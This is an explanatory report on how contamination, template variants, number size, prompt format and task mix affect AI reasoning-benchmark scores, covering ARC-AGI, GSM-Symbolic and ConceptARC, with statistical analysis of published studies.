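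A model's training is the same in both setups, so contamination alone can't explain a gap of 30 points or more between its scores. A score of 100% on the adapted setup doesn't rule out contamination either.

### What the rise says about contamination

Leaked answers probably don't explain most of the rise. The semi-private puzzles could have leaked, but Chen's program scored 91.25% on the fully private ARC-AGI-2 tasks while running offline, so high scores are possible without seeing the answers.

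Chen's result also makes GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% harder to interpret, because a system built for a contest on these puzzles scored about the same as a general-purpose model, though on different hidden tasks. A score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore no longer good evidence of general reasoning unless we also know how the system was prepared.

Systems that learned nothing from the web give some idea of how well a solver can do without contamination. CompressARC, a tiny network that trains only on the puzzle it is solving, scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with o3's 3.0% on the semi-private ones. But people who knew the format designed these systems for it, which can prepare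 a system for a test just as training data can.

Leading models were making rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2, but they scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. The drop doesn't establish that their earlier progress was mostly practice, because the new test also required exploration and the harness kept discarding the models' reasoning. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and it still scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so its low score can't have been due simply to an inability to reason about anything new.

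The score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. Published descriptions of the standard setup differ little between the two dates, so most of the increase presumably came from the model. Either better general reasoning or training on thousands of similar games could explain an increase this large.

ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-6 Astra's play found that the model kept and updated compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. This looks like working out a game, though a well-practised player would take good notes too. With the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people. Either the model infers rules from very little evidence, or it starts with good expectations about how such games work.

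It also scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none". This result fits ARC Prize's earlier warning that dense practice could remove the need to work things out during a test. But the run cost more than the other adapted runs, so the model may have reasoned in its visible replies.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robust its ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI knows yet. Recordings of its games could help answer that question. If the model acts on a hidden mechanic before anything on the screen has revealed it, that would be a strong sign that it had practised on similar games.

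The first scores on a new test are the most informative, because a model can't have been trained on a format that didn't exist when its training ended. ARC-AGI-3 partly lost this advantage because ARC Prize released three sample games in July 2025, eight months before the launch. ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas, is due in early 2027. If ARC Prize keeps the format secret until then and, from launch, lets models retain their own reasoning, the first results should be much easier to interpret than ARC-AGI-3's were in March 2026.

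## What happens when hand-written problems become templates

Inventing new kinds of puzzle is slow, as ARC Prize's game studio found. A faster way to update an overused test is to keep its hand-written problems and change the names and numbers. If a model has memorised the published problems, its score should drop on the new versions. But its score can also drop for other reasons, and researchers still disagree about the best-known experiment of this kind.

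### One problem and its template

The school maths problems in GSM8K need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The 1,319 test problems are public, so models may well have trained on them. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) picked 100 of the test problems at random, turned each into a template and generated 50 variants from each, 5,000 in all.

In one original problem, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62. The question is how many balls are in the tube, and the answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

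The template has slots for Sophie's name and for all the numbers, and the nephew can become a cousin or a brother. Mirzadeh and colleagues let the first three numbers range from 5 to 100 and the number of balls from 85 to 200. The total has to equal their sum. The first variant below is from their set, and the second is an invented one that fits the template:

| Problem | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Balls (the answer) |
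|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Sophie and her nephew | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Variant: Valeria and her nephew | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |
| Variant: Maria and her cousin | 12 | 25 | 64 | 211 | 110 |

This template allows about 100 million combinations of numbers, but the solution is always to add three numbers and subtract their sum from the total. The 5,000 variants therefore belong to only 100 puzzle families.

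People reviewed ten variants of each template. After testing the models, they rechecked any variant that fewer than two models had solved.

### Lower scores on the variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, all now out of date, on 50 sets of variants, each containing one variant of every problem. Twenty-one models scored higher on the originals than on most of the sets. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, solved 87% of the originals and an average of 79.1% of the variants. OpenAI's GPT-4o did almost equally well on both, with 95% and 94.9%.

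Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems were in the models' training data. They also conclude more broadly that these models match each problem to similar ones from training and imitate the solution steps, rather than reasoning formally. In their view, this explains why scores fell more when they changed the numbers than when they changed only the names.

That difference is consistent with memorisation, because a memorised answer of "14" is still right when Sophie is renamed Maria. It is also consistent with ordinary arithmetic mistakes, because changing a name doesn't change the sums.

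Some of the published scores look wrong. In five cases, a base model and its instruction-tuned version have identical averages and spreads on the variants. One of these base models, Gemma 7B, has the largest drop in the study, from 50% to 25.6%. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez repeated the test in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), the base model scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants. The instruction-tuned version scored 22.8% on the variants, so the original table probably lists the instruction-tuned model's score for both. Długosz and colleagues think the differences from the first study are mostly due to updated model files, but that wouldn't explain the identical scores.

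### What 5,000 variants are worth

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that the drops were statistically significant for most of the models they checked, meaning chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. But they treated each model's score on the original problems as exact, although it came from only 100 answers. If a model solves 80% of such problems, its score on 100 independent ones has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

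Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov allowed for this uncertainty in a 2025 blog post, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They found significant differences for only four of the 25 models. Three did worse on the variants and one did better. Two of the four, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, are among the models with suspicious scores. When they compared seven models from different families as a group, they found weak evidence of a drop.

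The 5,000 variants also carry less information than 5,000 independent problems would, for the same reason as the ARC-TGI puzzles: a model that solves one version of Sophie's problem will probably solve most of the others. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same template. It is 0 if one result says nothing about the other, and 1 if the model always gets all 50 right or all 50 wrong. With m variants per template, the variance of the average score grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

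1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 5,000 variants carry as much information as 5,000/25.5 ≈ 196 independent problems. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error rises from

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

to

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 196) ≈ 2.9 percentage points.

Generating more variants would hardly make the score more precise. Even with 5,000 per template, or half a million in all, the set would give only about as precise a score as 200 independent problems. Turning all 1,319 test problems into templates would help much more, lowering the standard error to about 0.8 points.

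The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but the published scores suggest that it is about right. In the repeat test, Gemma 7B's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If all the variants were independent, it would be about 5.0. Every set contains the same 100 templates, so the ratio of the two variances should be about 1 − ρ, which gives

ρ ≈ 1 − (3.5/5.0)² ≈ 0.51.

The same calculation for the other 19 models in the repeat test gives values from about 0.2 to 0.7, and the median for all 20 is 0.5.

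Comparing the originals with variants of the same templates cancels out much of the difference in difficulty between templates. But the models answered each original only once. Under the same assumptions, the standard error of the drop is again about 2.9 points, so a drop has to reach nearly 6 points to be significant at the 5% level.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under the assumptions Ivanova and colleagues make, but reject those assumptions. They argue that anyone who really understands a problem will solve every version that differs only in its names. Gemma 2 9B solved some original problems but failed versions with the names changed. This shows that the model was unreliable but, like the memorisation score, doesn't show whether the cause was memorisation or carelessness.

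### A baseline for each template

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the 25 models again, all of them open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. To deal with the clustering, they used a *mixed model*, a type of regression that gives each template its own baseline difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × V + uₜ

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. The term uₜ accounts for template t being easier or harder than average. The researchers wanted to estimate b, which is negative if variants are harder for the AI model than originals from the same template.

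They then checked how much b depended on which 100 problems happened to be in the test. For each AI model, they refitted the regression 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. If b is below zero in nearly all of these *bootstrap* samples, the drop is unlikely to come from a few unusual templates.

Only 8 of the 20 models' scores changed significantly, and all 8 fell. With 20 tests, about one should look significant by chance even if the variants made no difference. After a correction for this, only the drop for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, remained significant. It solved 60.0% of the originals and 39.7% of the variants.

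Długosz and colleagues conclude that the effect is much less common than the first study implied, but their scores suggest it may be more common than they think. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the variants, and scores fell by 5.3 points on average. Their test has trouble detecting drops below 6 points, so it will miss many real ones.

But those 19 drops aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same problems. If the variants are harder, nearly every model will do worse on them, whether or not it has memorised the originals.

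### Larger numbers

The template based on the Sophie problem can't generate the original problem, because the original answer is 14 balls and the template requires at least 85. Ivanova and colleagues pointed this out and suspected that other templates also used larger numbers than the original problems.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed this across the whole set with the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*. At every possible cut-off, they compared the share of numbers at or below it in the originals with the share in the variants. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. It was 0.12, so at some cut-off the share was 12 percentage points higher in the originals. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

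Mirzadeh and colleagues considered whether arithmetic mistakes mattered and thought they were unimportant. They checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. That difference is small, but a single mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. If a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. This would explain about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

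Arithmetic may matter more for other models. Ivanova and colleagues tested how often two small models added numbers correctly, then estimated each model's chance of getting all three calculations in Sophie's problem right. Switching from the template's number ranges to narrower ones that included the original numbers raised the estimate from 82.1% to 86.6% for Phi-3.5-mini, and by less than a percentage point for Llama 3 8B.

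To separate the two effects, Długosz and colleagues gave each problem a digit load, γ. They took the logarithm of every whole number n that appears in digits in the problem, and added these up:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

Making a number ten times larger adds 1 to the digit load, γ. Sophie's numbers (31, 8, 9 and 62) have a digit load of 5.1, and Valeria's (71, 47, 30 and 238) have one of 7.4. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra point of digit load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so going from Sophie's numbers to Valeria's would roughly halve those odds.

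The researchers added γ to the regression for the eight models whose scores had changed significantly. In the table, an odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of solving a variant are half the odds of solving an original from the same template:

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for digit load | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
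| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B (base) | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B (instruction-tuned) | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Four of the eight drops are no longer significant, but none of the odds ratios is close to 1. Larger numbers seem to explain much of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral, but none of it for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.

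Digit load is a rough measure because it leaves out fractions and words like "twice", and it treats adding two numbers the same as multiplying them. Some of the remaining drop could still come from arithmetic.

A single wrong answer can be hard to classify. On Valeria's problem, Mistral added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total, 238, from 158, got −80, and responded that the problem contained an error. The first mistake is in the arithmetic and the second is in how it set up the problem.

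### Changing the prompt

Both studies had placed eight worked examples before each question, in the standard wording for GSM8K. Długosz and colleagues tried four other formats on the eight models. One had reworded solutions, and another also listed the known quantities and what to find. In the other two, the model had to write a short Python program, which a computer then ran to do the arithmetic.

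Five of the eight models had no significant drop in any of the new formats. When the researchers also allowed for digit load, only 3 of the 32 combinations of model and format had a significant drop.

The reasons for the drop in scores seem to differ from model to model. Phi-2 solved 39.7% of the variants in the standard format but 66.6% with the simpler of the two program formats, slightly more than its 63% on the originals. So it could usually work out what to calculate, and its large drop probably came mostly from errors in the calculations. It also left many answers blank in the standard format.

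Gemma 2 9B improved from 61.1% to 71.2% on the variants when its examples listed the known quantities, but only from 69% to 72% on the originals. Apparently the standard format had helped it more with the published problems than with new versions. Długosz and colleagues can explain this only as reliance on patterns from training, and they conclude the same about Mathstral. These two models are the study's best evidence for the original interpretation.

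The new formats are much less informative for Llama 3 8B. With the reworded examples, it often gave no answer, and its score on the originals fell from 55% to 21%. Its drop on the variants was no longer significant, but its trouble with the format had already lowered its score so much that there was little room for a further drop.

### Rewrites that change the question

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added to each problem a clause meant to have no effect on the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. All the models did much worse on these problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1%.

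*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with added clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 variants. Scores fell about as much as in the first study. GPT-5.5 then removed every clause that a reasonable person might take into account, such as a second price for the same item. This left only 117 problems, on which the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

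This suggests that many of the models' mistakes were reasonable readings of ambiguous questions. But the filter may exaggerate the improvement, because a language model chose which clauses were clearly irrelevant and may have kept the ones that language models find easiest to ignore. The set of 117 problems is also too small to rule out a real drop of a few points.

### Searching for the hardest variants

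Variants with the same logic and clear wording can still differ a lot in difficulty. In another GSM-Symbolic template, a cook peels food and then sautés it in batches. If she peels 10 shrimps a minute and sautés 20 at a time for 10 minutes, 100 shrimps take 100/10 + (100/20) × 10 = 60 minutes. The template also allows 180 shrimps, peeled at 12 a minute and sautéed 45 at a time for 19 minutes. The steps are the same, but most people would find 180/12 + (180/45) × 19 = 91 harder to work out.

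In *LPDS* ("logic-preserving difficulty scaling"), Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) search for the variants that are hardest for a given model. They judge difficulty by collecting 200 of the model's correct responses to variants of a template and measuring how far its response to a new variant differs from them, rather than by looking at the numbers in the problem.

One of their measures counts how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the new response into the most similar correct one, adjusted for length. The other, the *Mahalanobis distance*, uses the model's internal activity while it writes the response:

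d = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is a list of numbers that describes the average activity for the new response, μ is the mean of these lists for the correct responses, and Σ describes how the correct responses vary around that mean. The formula gives more weight to differences that are rare among correct responses. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Symbolic problems, a randomly chosen wrong response had a larger distance than a randomly chosen correct one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

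The search starts from one version of a problem and changes one slot at a time. At each step, it keeps the versions with the largest distances and changes those further. Scores fell up to five times as much on the resulting variants as on randomly chosen ones. The seven models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, so this weakness isn't limited to the tiny models in the earlier studies.

This is a useful stress test for a developer who needs to know how badly a model can fail, but it is poor evidence of memorisation because the search looks for failures. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and fails one variant in ten of every template, always the same ones. It will score 90% on random variants and 0% on variants chosen by a perfect search. The variants can also be useful for training. Mondorf and colleagues found that models trained on harder variants became more consistently robust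 than models trained on easier ones.

### When a drop is evidence of memorisation

If a model reliably scores lower on regenerated problems, its success depends on details that don't change the solution steps. This matters to anyone who wants to use the model, whatever the cause. To attribute the drop to memorisation, researchers need variants as hard as the originals. They should match the size of the numbers and the kinds of calculation, keep the wording equally clear, and choose variants at random. They should also test more than one prompt format, including one that lets the model use a calculator.

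Researchers can't match variants to their originals in every respect, so a control group would help. People could write new problems in the style of GSM8K after a model's training has ended, and researchers could turn them into templates in the same way. The model can't have memorised the new problems, so any drop in its score from these originals to their variants must have another cause. If the score drops 8 points between the GSM8K originals and their variants, but 5 points between the new originals and theirs, memorisation could account for about 3 points of the GSM8K drop.

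Such a comparison needs far more than 100 templates. If each drop has a standard error of 2.9 points, the difference between the two has a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to reliably detect a 3-point effect. Detecting that effect at the 5% level would take roughly 700 templates of each kind, and people would have to write 700 new problems.

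## The same concepts in hand-made and generated puzzles

GSM-Symbolic's templates only changed the details of problems that people had already written. The puzzles in ConceptARC and ConceptARC-100 instead have different rules based on the same 16 concepts. People wrote the first set, and a program generated the second. Language models do much worse on the generated set, and it isn't obvious why.

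### ConceptARC

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, wanted to know whether a program that solves one ARC puzzle about counting, say, can also solve others. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "order" and "copy", and wrote ten tasks for each by hand. Every task has its own rule and three test grids, which makes 160 tasks and 480 test grids. (Later papers often count each test grid as a task.)

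Tasks about one concept can look very different. In one task about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, the solver keeps only the lines that point the same way. In a third, a grey line divides the grid, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they aren't. A program might find a shortcut for one of these, but it is unlikely to work for most of the ten tasks.

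The tasks were meant to be easy for people. With three guesses at each test grid, 415 people averaged about 91%, with averages ranging from 83% for "order" to 97% for "clean up". The 73% that Beger and colleagues report counts only first guesses. GPT-4 averaged about 19%. The winner of a 2020 ARC contest, a program that searches through combinations of 142 hand-coded grid operations, averaged 51%.

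Moskvichev and colleagues didn't think a program could have written the tasks. They thought only a system that already understood a concept in general could make interesting and varied tasks about it.

### Layouts, selectors and actions

Three years later, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a generator that has no such understanding. It assembles each task from three parts:

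- The layout determines what appears in the input grid.
- The selector picks the objects or cells that the rule applies to.
- The action changes them.

For example, a layout might have a hollow yellow rectangle with red dots around it. If the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the task is about "inside and outside". A selector that picks the objects above a reference object makes it a task about "above and below".

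Each concept limits which parts the program can combine. "Inside and outside" mainly limits the selector, and "count" limits the action. The parts also have to fit together, so a selector that depends on what is inside a container needs a layout with a container.

The researchers list 20 kinds of layout, 15 kinds of selector and 28 kinds of action. Taking one of each gives 20 × 15 × 28 = 8,400 combinations, though many of these don't fit together. Parts also have adjustable settings, and a task can use several parts at once, so there are many more possible rules than this. But a solver would only need to learn 63 kinds of part, so Chollet's worry about reverse-engineering a master program applies here too.

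The generator produced ConceptARC-100, which has 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts. Each of the 1,600 tasks has three demonstrations and ten test grids. Like ARC-TGI, the generator checks the demonstrations as a set, for instance by requiring them to vary in details that matter to the rule.

People inspected tasks throughout development and adjusted the generator. A research assistant then checked all 1,600 tasks and rejected about 99 (6.2%) because the rule was inconsistent or couldn't be determined from the demonstrations. The team corrected these, and a second full check found only four more bad tasks. An annotator who wasn't told the concepts identified the intended one in 96.75% of tasks. So a program can make varied tasks about a recognisable concept, at least when people design the parts and check the results.

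Hand-made tasks have faults too. Moskvichev and colleagues found a few ConceptARC tasks that were ambiguous, and a few that a solver could get right by copying the input. Beger and colleagues later found a misplaced cell in one of the demonstrations.

### Why scores fell by 23 points

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models on both sets, using the same prompt and running each model three times:

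| Model | Hand-made | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.67% | 63.48% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.03% | 58.00% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.86% | 45.41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.56% | 32.89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.01% | 28.07% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.56% | 10.50% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 22.57% | 7.06% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.89% | 4.04% |
| Average | 54.39% | 31.18% |

The models rank in the same order on both sets, so either set could be used to choose between them. The gap in the averages is too large to be due to chance. Even if a model always got all three test grids in a task right or all three wrong, 160 tasks would give a standard error of only about 4 points.

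#### Contamination

ConceptARC has been online since 2023, so the models may have trained on it. Mondorf and colleagues think the gap might support this, because they reviewed the generated tasks and judged them no harder than the originals, and perhaps easier. But they knew the generator well, and they didn't measure how often other people could solve its tasks.

Contamination probably isn't the main cause, because the weakest models lost about as much as the strongest, relative to where they started. Qwen3-8B's odds of a correct answer fell to 26% of their former level, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell to 27%. For all eight models, the figure was between 20% and 37%. Qwen3-8B got only 14% of the published grids right, so it can't have memorised many of them.

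The drop also varies greatly from concept to concept. These are averages over the eight models for the three concepts with the largest drops and the three with the smallest:

| Concept | Hand-made | Generated | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 69.9% | 14.2% | 55.7 |
| Same and different | 54.7% | 16.3% | 38.4 |
| Top and bottom (2D) | 67.9% | 31.2% | 36.7 |
| Complete shape | 51.5% | 38.0% | 13.5 |
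| Extend to boundary | 57.6% | 45.5% | 12.1 |
| Top and bottom (3D) | 42.6% | 32.7% | 10.0 |

The 160 tasks were published together, so a model that trained on the counting tasks probably trained on the others too. If memorisation explained the gap, we might expect the drops to be more alike across concepts. This argument isn't conclusive. Some answers are easier to memorise than others, and each concept has only ten hand-made tasks, so one or two unusual ones can noticeably change its average.

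Mondorf and colleagues have written programs for all the original ConceptARC tasks, so they could test for memorisation directly by using the programs to make new grids that follow the original rules. If scores didn't drop on the new grids, memorised answers couldn't explain the gap.

#### Harder versions of a concept

Tasks about the same concept can differ in difficulty, as the counting tasks show. In the hand-made tasks, the answer is usually just a bar, such as a single row with one coloured cell for each object. In the generated tasks, the solver has to draw the bar or stripes over the input grid, so it must also reproduce the rest of the grid. Qwen3.5-27B scored 91% on the hand-made counting tasks and 33% on the generated ones.

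Beger and colleagues had already noticed that the size of the answer affects how well models do. The models they tested did better than people at counting, where the output is often tiny, and far worse than people at "clean up", where they had to remove stray cells and reproduce the rest of a large grid. A low score on the generated counting tasks may therefore be weak evidence that a model can't count.

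Counting explains only a small part of the gap, though. Without it, the average drop shrinks from about 23 points to 21.

#### A different mix of tasks

The two sets could also differ in how often they use each kind of rule. Suppose a model solves 80% of simple tasks and 30% of complicated ones. It will score 70% on a test where eight in ten tasks are simple and 45% on a test where three in ten are, even though the model and the difficulty of each kind of task are the same.

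The mix of tasks is likely to differ between hand-made and generated puzzles. Someone writing ten tasks about a concept will probably start with the most natural ones. The generator is designed to favour parts it has used less often, so unusual actions, such as removing an object's outer layer or painting it as a checkerboard, come up more often than they otherwise would.

The models' internal activity suggests that these differences matter. Mondorf and colleagues compared each task with one that shared its label (an action or a concept) and one that didn't, and checked which was closer to it inside Qwen3.5-27B. At the layer where the effect was strongest, the task with the same action was closer 73.4% of the time and the task with the same concept 64.5%, where chance would be 50%. So the model may represent two tasks about "inside and outside" less similarly than two tasks from different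 concepts that both move objects. This is a correlation, and the researchers haven't shown that the model uses this structure to solve tasks.

A harder mix of tasks, with harder versions of some concepts, seems the most likely explanation for most of the gap, though contamination may add to it. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the parts used to build each generated task, so they could check this by comparing scores only on tasks with similar parts.

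### Getting all ten grids right

Each ConceptARC-100 task has ten test grids, which show how reliably a model applies a rule. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid right in 93.21% of tasks, but all ten in only 23.17%.

The model's overall accuracy was 63.48%. If it had that chance of success on every grid, it would get all ten grids right in only about 1% of tasks. If it understood each rule perfectly or not at all, it would get all ten right in 63% of tasks and none in the rest. The real results lie between these extremes, so the model often has a method that works on some grids and fails on others.

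The model may have found a rule that is only partly right, or found the right rule and made mistakes in applying it. Even occasional mistakes lower this kind of score a lot, since a model that has the right rule but gets one grid in ten wrong on average will get all ten right only 35% of the time. Running the model repeatedly on the same grids would help to separate the two explanations, because a faulty rule should fail on the same grids each time, while occasional mistakes should fall on different grids.

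Some of the tasks could still be faulty despite the checks. But at least one model solved all ten test grids in 68.88% of the tasks, so most of the tasks that Qwen3.5-27B didn't fully solve are evidently solvable.

### What practice on the same rules can do

Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC, a network with only 18 million parameters that processes grids much as an image model would. It learned from the three demonstrations for each of the 1,600 tasks, and stored what it learned about each task in a separate set of numbers. At test time, it received a new grid and the numbers for the grid's task. It got 17.59% of the test grids right, more than Qwen3-32B, which is almost 1,800 times its size.

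The researchers then used the generator to make more examples and retrained VARC with 24 per task instead of three. Its accuracy on the same test grids rose to 77.4%, higher than that of any of the language models. The share of tasks in which it got all ten test grids right rose from 2% to 58.3%.

This is a clear case of family learning. VARC had never seen the test grids, so it wasn't recalling answers, but it had practised all 1,600 rules. It would need more training before it could attempt a new one. The language models had to work out each rule from three demonstrations, so a fairer comparison would give them 24 demonstrations as well.

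A generator also increases the risk that a model has practised for a test. VARC learned fairly little from three examples per task, the number in a typical hand-made test, but the same rules became easy once a program could supply more examples. Hand-made tasks lose the protection of having few examples when someone writes generators for them, as Hodel and Moffitt did for ARC's public training tasks.

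People seem to benefit much less from practice when every task has a new rule. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave people up to 75 hand-made ARC tasks in one session. One group of 220 saw the tasks in random order. As the session went on, people began their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. Tiredness may have hidden a small benefit from practice.

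### Right answers for unintended reasons

Writing every task by hand doesn't stop solvers from finding shortcuts. The study in which Beger and colleagues compared o3's stated rules with people's also covered two other models from 2025. Members of the team judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or wrong. The table shows the results for text input with Python allowed:

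| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns break down only the correct answers. o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule with a little over 27% of its correct answers, Gemini with about the same share, and Claude with about 19%.

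We can work out from these figures how often each solver both got a grid right and gave the intended rule. This happened on 55% of all grids for o3 and about 44% for the other two models. For people, it was between 54% and 68%, depending on what the unclassified rules were, so people probably did better than o3 by this measure.

Classifying rules takes judgement, and when four team members independently classified 192 of the rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. A model's stated rule also might not be what produced its answer, although the two matched in more than 90% of the cases the team examined. When each model attempted 48 of the test grids three times, its rules fell into the same class all three times for only a little over half of the grids.

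#### Colours as numbers

Many of the unintended rules treated the colour codes as quantities, as Claude's "second smallest" rule did. One task is to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two.

To see how this could fit the demonstrations, suppose all the objects are the same size and are, from top to bottom, red (2), cyan (8) and green (3). The intended rule removes red and green because of their positions. Gemini's rule also removes them, because 2 and 3 are the lowest numbers. If cyan is instead at the top, red in the middle and green at the bottom, the intended rule removes cyan and green, but Gemini's still removes red and green. On the real task, Gemini's rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

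The people in the study saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have made this mistake. They might have used number rules too if they had seen rows of digits. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are less prone to shortcuts in general.

Other shortcuts did not involve numbers. In one task, the solver must find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one, and it would have worked on all three of the task's test grids. Adding more test grids reveals a shortcut like this only if they include cases where it gives the wrong answer.

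#### Replacing the digits

Beger and colleagues also ran a kind of relabelling test. They gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, replacing each digit with a symbol such as a question mark or a percent sign. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

They attribute this to overfitting to the number code during training on ARC tasks. This is plausible, but a model might process a grid of punctuation marks less accurately than a grid of digits even if it had never been trained on ARC. Shuffling the ten digits instead would avoid this problem.

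### When pictures hide ability

Giving the models pictures removes the number shortcuts, but with pictures and Python, accuracy fell to 29.2% for o3, 6.9% for Claude and 5.8% for Gemini.

The models understood more of the tasks than these scores suggest. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids and Claude for 14.4%. Gemini stated it for 23.5%, about four times as often as it drew the right grid. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and one wrong cell is enough to fail. Python helped o3 a great deal, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grid. Without Python, o3 scored only 5.6%.

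Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated seeing from reasoning more directly. They had a model describe each picture separately, so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule. A model then tried to solve the puzzle using these descriptions. On three sets of visual puzzles, including Mini-ARC, models did much better this way than with only the pictures. A weaker model given a stronger model's descriptions did almost as well as the stronger model working from pictures alone.

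The researchers read through the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to misread pictures. They assigned each failure to its earliest mistake, so a model that misread a picture might still have failed to find the rule if it had seen the picture correctly. Perfect vision might therefore fix fewer than 80% of the failures.

Both studies used models that are now old. Newer models can read puzzle images far better, as GPT-5.6 Sol's score on VRIQ's matrices shows. But people and models still often receive the same puzzle in different forms, and the form can change a model's score by more than 40 points.

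### Five uses of one rule

Judging stated rules by hand is slow. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, have programs check a model's grasp of a rule instead. After seeing the demonstrations for an ARC task, the model has to use the rule in five ways, each in a separate conversation:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
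- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

Five models from early 2026 solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary test grids for the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but passed all five uses on only 21% to 58% of the tasks.

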